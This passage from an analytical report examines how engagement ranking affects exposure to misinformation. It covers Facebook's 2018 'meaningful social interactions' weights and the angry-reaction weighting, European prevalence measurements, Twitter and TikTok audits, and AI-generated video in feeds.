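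The experiment could also have missed a benefit of ranking. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, described earlier, competition for engagement can lead creators to improve quality along with clickbait. If creators responded to ranking by checking their facts more carefully, people with chronological feeds would benefit too, so the experiment would not detect the improvement. The Facebook results rule out only a large immediate increase in exposure from the ranked feed of late 2020, and even that result includes the effect of Meta's rules.

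Spillovers between connected users also make the groups more alike, which can hide a real effect. As Iyer notes, people in the chronological group on Facebook still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. A friend might find a false story because the ranking promoted it, then share it with someone in the chronological group. People also talk to each other away from the platform. If one member of a household sees a false claim and tells another, both may believe it, although it appeared in only one of their feeds.

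The reshare experiment has the same problem, because it removed reshares from some people's feeds while everyone else continued to share. If Facebook had removed them for all its users, pages that depend on viral posts would have reached fewer people and might have gained fewer followers or stopped publishing. The fall in exposure to untrustworthy sources could then have been much larger than 30.6%. Reliable news sites would also have lost readers, so the effect on what people know is harder to predict.

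These experiments were also short. The longest changed people's feeds for about three months, and most participants had used ranked feeds for much longer. Turning off a ranked feed for a few months does not show how people would behave if they had never used one, as Gauthier and colleagues' results illustrate. This matters most for discernment, because people may learn which kinds of post to trust over several years, and a test at the end of one election season would pick up little of that. But the short-term effects on feelings that Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues found may fade, so it would be wrong to estimate a year's effect by multiplying a week's effect by 52.

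Platforms could reduce some of these problems by giving everyone in a city or country the same version of the feed instead of selecting individuals. Friends would then mostly have the same version, and local creators would have time to adapt to it. The results would be less precise, because an experiment on twenty countries has only twenty units to compare, however many people live in them. A platform can also change its ranking for everyone at once, as Facebook did in 2018. Creators and networks then respond in full, but no unaffected group remains to show what would have happened without the change.

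## Facebook's 2018 change of objective and what its staff found

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking every user's News Feed by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The change is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021, and news organisations reported their contents in detail. The documents include measurements, but also outsiders' complaints and staff opinions, which are weaker evidence.

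### What counted as meaningful

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the 2018 change was meant to improve people's well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and Zuckerberg expected time on Facebook to fall. In the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

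Each interaction earned points. A CNN report by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives these values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens" (roughly, words). (Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for accepting an invitation, but the other values match.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, while a like earned at most 1 unless closer relationships had multipliers above 1.

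The feed ranked posts by predictions of these interactions, so MSI was an engagement score with new weights. In the earlier bridge example, the council notice would score 0.50 and the doubtful clip 1.58, if every share is a plain reshare and every reply is long enough to count as significant.

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who responded to a post mattered more to people than how they responded. The staff also used results from experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post in return, so the weights partly reflected what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts. Surveys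 of this kind could not have shown whether the new objective favoured accurate posts.

### How publishers and parties responded

By Facebook's own measures, the update worked. According to Metz, a 2019 research note found that it had increased revenue, the number of daily users, and likes and comments between users. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to the note, people spent more time looking at their feeds.

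In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and "junky science", and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, so he was not a neutral source. But a Facebook researcher checked the pattern that November and found that links to BuzzFeed and to 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative.

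Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the update had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a motive to blame the algorithm. They still support the premise that creators copy what the recommender promotes, but they are weaker evidence about false content, since an attack on an opponent can be accurate.

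The update may also have reduced some false content. One internal memo reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and the multipliers favoured interactions between such people. Traffic to Breitbart, a far-right news site that fact-checkers had often criticised, fell by 46% in the first half of 2018, compared with 12% for ABC News. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, recalled Facebook telling Republicans in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation. No known published figure compares the amount of false content in the feed before and after the update, so the update's net effect on false content is unknown.

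### False content among reshared posts

Facebook's researchers worried most about reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in internal memos. Social Media Today quotes a leaked study in which 38% of views of misinformation links and 65% of views of misinformation photos came after at least two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of posts from Facebook Pages. That comparison exaggerates the difference if Pages reach most of their audience directly through followers. A fairer test would compare false links and photos with accurate ones from similar accounts.

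Staff traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In a simplified, invented example, a user has a 2% chance of resharing a rumour, and a reshare would lead to 100 points' worth of reactions from other people. The rumour's score rises by 2 points, the value of two likes, even if this user has no interest in it. Downstream MSI credited a post with other users' reactions, whereas a longer horizon in RL would credit it with the same user's later visits.

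Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal memo, also refers to "proven effects on misinformation" but gives no figures. The memo proposes removing the component for every subject in countries at risk of violence, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. It describes a planned month-long test of this change and two limits on reshares, one that slowed posts that were spreading quickly and one that demoted posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. None of the three measures required judging whether a post was true.

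In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal for a wider change. According to Stepanov's memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The proposed fix to the objective would therefore be judged by that same objective. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

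### Five points for anger

The angry reaction had a similar history. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's ranking counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from September 2020. For most of this time, a user who clicked "angry" to object to a post helped to promote it.

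In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, anti-vaccine posts and low-quality news. This association doesn't show how much of the false content people saw because of the weight given to angry reactions, since such posts also attracted other reactions. Better evidence came when Facebook set that weight to zero and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. According to one document, users' activity didn't change. No report gives the size of the reductions. Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments. It is unclear whether its staff measured the effect of the angry-reaction change separately.

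The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. The Post reported 11 billion loves a week and 429 million angry reactions, which supports that ratio. At five points each, loves earned 55 billion points a week and angry reactions about 2 billion. The objection is a fair criticism of the claim that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. But a post that infuriates people may get few loves, so the weight on "angry" could matter a great deal for the posts that the data scientists were worried about.

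Facebook's demotions also had little effect on posts with very high scores. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

### Ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness

The clearest measured effect on false claims comes from a test on vaccine posts. *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (2021), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes how researchers ranked these posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12% less content making claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from health authorities.

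This is direct evidence that engagement ranking gave false vaccine claims more exposure than a realistic alternative would have. The effect is modest, since about 88% of the debunked content remained. The result is compatible with the 2020 experiment in which a chronological feed increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, because ranking by date removes engagement without replacing it with a measure of reliability.

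One employee who read the results in March 2021 assumed that Facebook would launch the change as soon as possible. Facebook adopted many of the study's suggestions, but not until the following month, and shelved others. It said it needed time to consider the suggestions. Critics blamed the delay on the pursuit of profit, but the reported documents don't establish the reason.

### Facebook's reply and later disclosures

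Facebook rejected the broader accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. His statement addressed polarisation but not false content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares. If she was right, comparing the feed before and after the change can't show what would happen without engagement ranking, because both versions used it.

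Later disclosures add few measurements. In March 2026 the BBC published claims by company insiders, in a report that MyJoyOnline reprinted. A Meta engineer said senior managers had told him to allow more "borderline" content, including conspiracy theories, to compete with TikTok. If his account is right, Meta loosened the rules around its ranking, which could expose users to more false content even if the engagement score stayed the same. An earlier internal Facebook memo, which also reflects staff opinion, describes public-policy staff routinely reviewing major ranking changes and influencing penalties for publishers that repeatedly posted misinformation.

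Rijo (2026), in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, reports that Jeff Horwitz, one of the two *Journal* reporters, cited an internal memo suggesting that people distrusted Meta but kept logging in. This makes lost trust less likely to push the company towards accuracy. But people can distrust a company without feeling that a particular post has fooled them, so the memo doesn't show how they respond when they discover that a post is fake.

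### Surveys before and after the update

Germano and colleagues, whose model predicts that heavier weights on likes and shares make a feed more extreme, looked for such an effect in surveys. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups changed over the same period:

effect = (change among people exposed to the update) − (change among people not exposed)

If extreme views became 6 percentage points more common among Facebook users and 1 point more common among others, the estimated effect would be 5 points. The method assumes that, without the update, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

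Germano and colleagues used 26,558 responses to surveys in Italy by the polling company Ipsos, from June 2017 to June 2018, to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the update, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from an overall starting level of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the update, and the difference became significant from the third month after it.

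The internet users' scores also rose on a measure of sympathy for one's own party and antagonism towards others. Germano and colleagues describe the increase as around 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in their table give about 0.12, a small effect.

The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. Most internet users in Italy were on Facebook, but "the internet" also includes news sites and other platforms. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, in which anti-establishment parties made large gains. The estimates grew when the researchers left out January to March, so the campaign alone doesn't explain them. People who followed politics online could still have responded differently from others to the election result and the months of coalition talks that followed.

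The American analysis can identify Facebook users directly. It uses 11,234 responses to six Pew Research Center surveys between 2016 and 2019 to compare Facebook users with users of other social media. The share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, depending on the statistical controls, from an overall level of 19%. One of the four estimates was not significant even at the 10% level. Only three surveys, at irregular intervals, preceded the update, so there is little evidence that the two groups had been changing at the same rate before it.

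The mix of Facebook users may also have changed. In March 2018, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of users. If moderate people were more likely to leave Facebook afterwards, the remaining users would be more extreme on average even if nobody had changed their views.

These results are suggestive evidence that the update made people's politics more extreme and, in Italy, increased hostility to other parties. The analysis used no questions about belief in false claims or about discernment, so it provides no evidence that people came to believe more false claims or became less discerning. Germano and colleagues suggest that the chronological-feed experiment may have found no change in polarisation because it was short and altered only some people's feeds.

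### Choosing an objective by hand

People chose Facebook's weights, so the case provides no evidence that RL discovered a way to manipulate anyone. It shows that an ordinary ranker can reward material the company's own staff consider harmful when the objective counts an angry click as a sign of value. An RL policy trained on the same points would also have been rewarded for promoting posts that made people angry, and would probably have been better at finding them.

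A fixed list of weights makes some faults easier to repair. Once Facebook's staff had evidence about the angry reaction, they could change one number. In a system like Kuaishou's, where a neural network combines the predictions differently for each user, engineers could still drop angry reactions from the training target, but would find it harder to work out how much anger had contributed to any one ranking. Even at Facebook, the evidence alone didn't determine the weight. According to a July 2020 document, staff consulted the communications team about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

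MSI's lack of an accuracy measure was a more serious problem than any one weight. Because Facebook's data scientists tracked misinformation separately from MSI, they could see that setting the angry reaction's weight to zero helped. Activity data alone would have shown no difference between the two versions.

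## Measurements of live feeds: how much false content they carry and how well it performs

Facebook's staff could count false posts using the company's own data, but outside researchers have to build their own samples. One of the broadest recent samples comes from SIMODS, a project that the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback runs with several European partners. It covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers 17 March to 13 April 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025. There is no known third measurement.

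In both measurements, TikTok had the highest share of false or misleading posts and LinkedIn the lowest. Accounts that repeatedly posted falsehoods got more reactions per follower than reliable accounts on every platform except LinkedIn. These figures measure what people saw and reacted to, but not how much of it the recommenders caused.

### How SIMODS samples and labels posts

The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language, covering the Russia–Ukraine war, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Covid-19". The rest were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The first wave collected about 2.6 million posts with 24 billion views, and the second about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. A language model then removed irrelevant material such as sport and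 celebrity gossip.

The researchers sampled 500 of the remaining posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. The results therefore approximate what people saw rather than what accounts published.

Professional fact-checkers gave each relevant post one of five labels:

- False or misleading: it states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm.
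- Credible: it gives accurate information on an important subject.
- Unverifiable: it can't be judged either way, usually because it is an opinion.
- Borderline: it supports a misleading narrative without necessarily saying anything false.
- Abusive: it contains no misinformation but is harmful in another way, such as hate speech.

Science Feedback calculates prevalence as

false or misleading / (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable)

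This fraction excludes borderline and abusive posts from both the numerator and the denominator. A second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of the posts, and in the second wave the two agreed 85% of the time.

| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | Engagement premium, spring 2025 | Engagement premium, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% | 25.0% | 2 | 2 |
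| Facebook | 13.4% | 14.9% | 7 | 9 |
| X | 10.6% | 10.6% | 4–5 | 10 |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12.3% | 8 | 11 |
| Instagram | 8.0% | 7.7% | 5 | 4 |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% | 1.0% | None | None |

Health was the largest subject, accounting for about 43% of the false or misleading posts in each wave. In October, the most common narrative was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. Prevalence also varied widely around the four-country averages. On TikTok in October, it was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

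### How far to trust the prevalence figures

The choice of keywords makes the estimates more uncertain than the published margins of error suggest. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the first wave by repeatedly drawing new sets of keywords from the original list and recalculating the results, while also allowing for labelling errors. The 95% interval for TikTok ran from 14.8% to 26.9%, compared with 17.9% to 22.6% when it included only the uncertainty from sampling posts.

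When choosing ambiguous and misinformation-related keywords, the fact-checkers dropped any that returned no viral misinformation in the first 20 results. This probably pushed the prevalence figures above the true level for these topics. Weighting by views doesn't correct this bias, because an accurate post that contained none of the keywords could not enter the sample, however popular it was. LinkedIn was the only platform to supply a random sample of posts, so its low figure may partly reflect the different collection method.

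The rise on TikTok is also uncertain. Science Feedback used the same keyword approach in both waves, which makes the comparison fairer. But it found a significant increase only on TikTok and YouTube, and it gained access to those platforms' research interfaces only in time for the second wave. More false content may have circulated on both, or the new data may have included a different mix of videos.

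### What the engagement premium measures

The premium compares engagement with low-credibility and high-credibility accounts. Low-credibility accounts had shared at least two false or misleading posts, while at least 95% of a high-credibility account's posts had to be trustworthy. Engagement is the average number of likes, comments and shares combined, per post per 1,000 followers. On X in October 2025, it was 11.9 for low-credibility accounts and 1.26 for high-credibility ones, a ratio of about 9.4, which Science Feedback gives as about 10.

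Some of the published ratios match the averages less closely. The October averages give a premium of nearly 8 for Facebook instead of the published 9, and 3 for Instagram instead of 4. The first report's YouTube averages give almost 10 instead of 8, which would make the later increase to 11 much smaller.

The comparison is between accounts and includes the accurate posts of unreliable accounts, so it can't show that a false post gets more reactions than a true one from the same account. Science Feedback still calls the premium an indicator of algorithmic amplification and recommends that platforms change their recommenders to reduce it. Its earlier analysis of 195 accounts, before the 2024 European elections, found a similar advantage but had a more cautious title, *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*.

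An invented example shows how a large premium can arise even when the algorithm doesn't favour unreliable sources. A reliable newspaper posts 20 times a day, and an unreliable commentator posts twice a day. The feed shows each follower one randomly chosen post a day from each account, and 2% of the people who see a post react to it.

| | Newspaper | Commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
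| Posts per day | 20 | 2 |
| Viewers per post | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reactions per post | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reactions per post per 1,000 followers | 1 | 10 |

The commentator has a premium of 10, about the same as low-credibility accounts on X. The feed treats the commentator and the other account alike, and their audiences are equally responsive, so the entire difference comes from how often the two accounts post. If the commentator's fans reacted twice as often, the premium would be 20, even though the feed would still not favour the commentator.

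### Account size, views and politics

Account size can also distort the comparison, because smaller accounts tend to get more reactions per follower. On X, low-credibility accounts averaged 115,000 followers in October, compared with about a million for high-credibility ones. Science Feedback therefore repeated the analysis within four bands of follower numbers and concluded that the results were generally unchanged.

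Its figures suggest that account size explains a good deal of the premium on some platforms. Within size bands, YouTube's overall premium of 11 falls to between 2.4 and 6.6, and Facebook's falls to between 4 and 8. TikTok has no significant premium except among accounts with more than 360,000 followers. On X, the premium ranges from 3 to 28 and is highest among the largest accounts. So low-credibility accounts usually do better than reliable ones of similar size, but often by less than the overall premiums suggest.

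The way the researchers found accounts could also inflate the premium. One of their two lists contained the most-viewed accounts on each platform in each language. A small account can make that list only if its posts reach far beyond its followers. The other list came mainly from fact-checkers' own experience and gave broadly similar results, so selection is less likely to explain the whole premium. But fact-checkers may also be more likely to notice small accounts whose posts go viral.

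Views are closer than reactions to what a recommender controls. Interactions per follower can be split into two parts:

interactions per follower = views per follower × interactions per view

On X, low-credibility posts got about five times as many views and ten times as many interactions per follower as the comparison group's posts, so viewers were roughly twice as likely to react to them. On TikTok, they got about twice as many of each, so viewers reacted to both groups' posts at about the same rate. The extra views could come from the recommender, but they could also come from posting habits, searches or people sharing the posts elsewhere.

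Between the two waves, high-credibility accounts on TikTok gained followers at an average of 4.3% a month, and low-credibility accounts at 1.6%. TikTok can therefore have the highest prevalence of false content even while its high-credibility accounts grow faster. On X, low-credibility accounts grew faster, at 1.4% a month compared with 0.4% for high-credibility accounts.

An older American study suggests that engagement with misinformation also depends on a source's political leaning. In *Far-right news sources on Facebook more engaging* (2021), Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues examined posts from before and after the 2020 election. According to WHYY's *Far-right misinformation is thriving on Facebook*, the data covered more than 8 million posts from almost 3,000 news sources over five months. Far-right pages that frequently spread misinformation had 65% more engagement per follower than other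 far-right pages. Among left-leaning, centrist and slightly right-leaning sources, those with a reputation for misinformation had less engagement than the others. In an interview published by GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, Edelson said the simplest explanation was that users in these groups didn't find such sources credible.

Facebook replied that engagement is not the same as how many people see a post, which is a fair objection to using either study as a measure of exposure. The political difference also makes it hard to argue that Facebook's ranking favours falsehood as such, since falsehood was associated with higher engagement in one part of the platform's news audience and lower engagement in the rest. SIMODS excluded politicians' accounts from its main comparison but did not adjust for the politics of the remaining accounts.

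### Impressions on Twitter in early 2023

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2024) compared how often users viewed tweets that linked to low- and high-credibility websites. It used each tweet's view count, or impressions, which Twitter made available to researchers for a few months. The data covered about 2.7 million tweets on Covid-19 and climate change from 15 to 29 January 2023.

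Corsi sorted the tweets into 16 groups, using four levels of engagement and four levels of author follower count. Within each group, he compared the average impressions of low- and high-credibility tweets, and he repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. Low-credibility tweets about Covid-19 received 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility ones, and those about climate change received 95.8% more. The Covid-19 result is uncertain, because the difference was positive in only 84.4% of the resamples, compared with 97.9% for climate change.

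Most of the advantage came from the highest-engagement tweets by authors with the most followers. In that group, low-credibility tweets about Covid-19 had 30.2% more impressions, and those about climate change had 129% more. The advantage was also much larger among accounts that Twitter had verified under its old system for prominent users.

This is closer to a measure of the algorithm's effect than a premium per follower is, because it measures exposure and partly accounts for audience size. But the groups were broad, so a low-credibility account could still have a much larger or smaller audience than the high-credibility accounts in its group. Impressions also include views that ranking did not affect, such as those in the chronological feed.

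Matching on engagement creates another difficulty. Suppose two tweets each get 100 reactions, but one has 10,000 views and the other 12,000. A smaller proportion of the second tweet's viewers reacted, so a ranker that promotes posts because people react to them would not obviously favour it. Corsi's result therefore suggests that low-credibility tweets got more exposure than their engagement would predict, but it does not show that engagement ranking promoted them.

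The low-credibility tweets were not necessarily false. In the group with the most engagement and followers, the low-credibility tweet with the most impressions linked to a *Daily Mail* story about an army unit monitoring critics of Britain's lockdowns.

The finding is also dated. Corsi says that Twitter's recommender changed significantly after January 2023, and *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) reports that the company restricted academic access to the data that June. In Li and Gao's later election data from X, low-credibility posts received about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. This seems to conflict with Corsi's finding, but both results could be true of the same feed, because Li and Gao's figure is an average over all posts, while Corsi compared tweets with similar engagement and follower numbers.

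### Test accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers can observe a recommender more directly by creating accounts, giving them a viewing history and recording what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control what each account watches, they can rule out many differences between real users as explanations for what it recommends.

A 2020 audit of YouTube misinformation by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra collected more than 56,000 videos from search results and recommendations on five topics, including the moon landing and vaccines. After test accounts watched videos promoting a conspiracy theory, YouTube recommended more such videos to them on every topic except vaccines. The age, gender and location assigned to a new test account made no significant difference to its search results.

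These results describe YouTube as it was several years ago. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports that early audits of YouTube found that following its recommendations led to more extreme videos, while recent ones have found that it tends to lead users towards popular, mainstream content. One audit of YouTube's short videos found a rapid move from political topics to entertainment.

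Pecher and colleagues audited TikTok in September 2025 and January 2026 using 68 American accounts. They first gave most accounts an interest in one of four subjects: the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Each of these accounts searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took a particular side. It then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's recommended feed for 15 days. A language model identified the videos that matched the account's interests, and the account skipped the rest.

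In one group of 32 accounts, the researchers also established an interest in cooking. Videos matching the accounts' interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but almost all of them were about cooking. A second group of 32 started with only the polarising subject, although these accounts also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared. The number of videos about the original subject varied enormously:

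| Subject | Videos shown to eight accounts over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics quickly grew to 60–80% of the feed and stayed there. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking overtook them after about five days. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two videos about vaccines in the whole period. However, accounts interested in flat-earth claims mostly saw videos supporting those claims for as long as the subject stayed in their feeds.

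This is evidence against the idea that TikTok automatically shows people more and more conspiracy content once they show an interest in it. Either a rule that suppresses certain subjects or a shortage of popular videos about them could explain the pattern. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity is the full explanation, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics had similar levels of use. But the accounts also watched every cooking video in full, liked it and bookmarked it, so a recommender trained on engagement could be expected to show them more cooking videos.

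The audit has other limits. All the accounts were new and automated, and TikTok may treat such accounts differently from established users. The researchers classified videos by subject and viewpoint, not by accuracy, so their results don't show how much misinformation the 5,117 political videos contained. The result also doesn't contradict Science Feedback's high figure for TikTok in Europe. Much of the false content there concerned diets and natural remedies, and an account trained on vaccine videos would not necessarily reveal how often TikTok recommends videos about diets or remedies.

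### The 2018 study of true and false news

The most cited finding on this subject predates all of these measurements. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's 2018 study in *Science* followed about 126,000 chains of retweets, known as cascades, from 2006 to 2017, using stories that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories reached more people, spread faster and passed through longer chains than true ones, and users were 70% more likely to retweet them. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large audiences don't explain the difference.

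Most of this period came before Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, so the study is mainly evidence about what people chose to share and provides little evidence about engagement ranking. Its main sample included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, but the researchers found similar results in a second sample that students had checked.

In 2021, Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, because larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever their content. Nearly all the differences in shape and speed disappeared, which removed the evidence that false news spreads through a network in a distinctive way. False stories still produced larger cascades, as one would expect if people were simply more likely to pass them on.

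A recommender could add to this tendency. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, simulated several common recommenders using real records of who had shared which stories on Twitter. Those that relied on an item's popularity or on users' social connections contributed most to the spread of misinformation. That fits the 2018 finding, since false stories that people share more will also count as more popular.

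### Why low and high figures can both be right

Different denominators alone could produce the gap between Science Feedback's figure of about 15% for Facebook and the 2020 finding that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American user saw there, although the countries and years also differ. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, 80 might be credible, unverifiable or false posts about politics, health and similar subjects, and the other 920 might be holiday photographs, football and jokes. If 12 of the 80 are false, the prevalence is 15% by Science Feedback's definition, which counts only those 80 posts, and 1.2% of the whole feed.

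The measured share of low-credibility content can also vary widely within the same data, depending on which tweets are counted. Corsi's collection included 87,769 tweets that linked to low-credibility sites. These were about 3% of all the tweets, most of which had no link to a rated site, but about 32% of the tweets that linked to a site he classed as low- or high-credibility.

Whether false content appears to be a growing or shrinking problem can depend on which sites researchers count. The German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with False Content Producers Plummeted on Twitter and Facebook* uses NewsGuard's ratings to examine the second quarter of 2021. Sites that presented information irresponsibly had a record share of Facebook interactions with American sites, while engagement with sites that repeatedly published false content fell sharply.

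| Measurement | What it counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback, Facebook, October 2025 | Posts judged false or misleading | False, credible and unverifiable posts on five topics, weighted by views | 14.9% |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | Everything from untrustworthy sources | Everything the median user saw | 1.1% |
| German Marshall Fund, Facebook, spring 2021 | Interactions with irresponsible sites | Interactions with American sites | About 20% |
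| Corsi, Twitter, January 2023 | Tweets linking to low-credibility sites | All tweets collected on two topics | About 3% |
| Corsi, Twitter, January 2023 | Tweets linking to low-credibility sites | Tweets linking to low- or high-credibility sites | About 32% |

A sample weighted by views counts someone who watches 500 videos a day far more heavily than someone who watches five. If heavy users see a higher proportion of misinformation, false posts will make up a larger share of all views than of the median user's feed.

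Estimating how likely a TikTok video about health or politics is to mislead requires a denominator like Science Feedback's. For the effect on all the information a typical user takes in, misleading content as a share of everything they see is more useful.

None of these studies measures ambiguous content. Science Feedback's figure for TikTok rises from 25% to 43% when it adds borderline and abusive posts, but a borderline post may not be ambiguous. Its researchers excluded satire and humour as irrelevant, and would probably have excluded a staged rescue too.

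## AI-generated video in feeds, and whether viewers can tell what is real

Researchers can directly measure how often viewers confuse realistic AI-generated video with real footage, because they know which clips are real. In experiments with 2025 video generators, viewers picked out the real clips only somewhat better than chance. Feeds already show a good deal of AI-generated video, although many counts include cartoons and other clips that hardly anyone would mistake for real footage.

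### How much AI-generated video people see

Science Feedback's fact-checkers measured misinformation on six platforms in October 2025 and looked for AI-generated images and video in the posts they judged false or misleading. They found some in 24% of these posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram, and none on LinkedIn. More than half of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and YouTube was about health.

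Most false or misleading posts contained no visible AI content. On TikTok, they made up 25% of the posts that the project counted, and 24% of them had AI visuals. False or misleading posts with AI visuals were therefore about 6% of all the TikTok posts counted, and about 2% on YouTube. The true figures are probably higher, because the fact-checkers judged the visuals by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text.

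Science Feedback reports that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. None of its figures for individual platforms is above 14%, so they can't be the share labelled on each platform. They add up to roughly 16.5% and are probably each platform's contribution to the total.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026, gives a much higher figure for a much broader category, "AI slop", a common name for careless AI output mass-produced to collect views. The company opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos in its feed (59%) as slop. The same test on a new YouTube account found 104 in 500 (21%).

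One account can't show how much the result varies, and a new user's feed is not yet tailored to their tastes, so established users may see a very different mix. Kapwing also sampled 10,742 videos under popular tags. Slop made up 57% of the children's videos and about a third of those on science, health and history, but less than 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion.

The category is also a poor match for false or ambiguous content. Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals and cheaply made compilations with AI-written scripts and voiceovers, so its count includes a cartoon of a singing lemon but misses any fake that the person counting takes for real. Constantin (2026) adds in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* that the classification was manual and subjective, and that Kapwing, a video-editing platform, has a commercial interest in the subject.

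*Drowning in AI Slop*, an independent audit by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), comes closer to measuring ambiguous content. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Their definition of "deepfake", taken from EU guidelines, covers more than fake videos of famous people. A post counted if it realistically showed something that exists or plausibly could, and if it might look authentic to a viewer with little digital experience.

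Of the 400 posts that the researchers found by searching for keywords such as "war" and "flood", 43 (11%) were deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 had a label from the platform or the creator. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, and they missed some. Five posts that they had coded as unclear or as having no such signs turned out to have a platform's AI label.

The 11% describes search results on risky subjects, not the contents of an ordinary feed. None of the three counts compares a ranked feed with a chronological one, so they show that people can encounter a lot of AI-generated material, but not how much of it they see because of engagement ranking.

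### How cheap generation changes what creators can do

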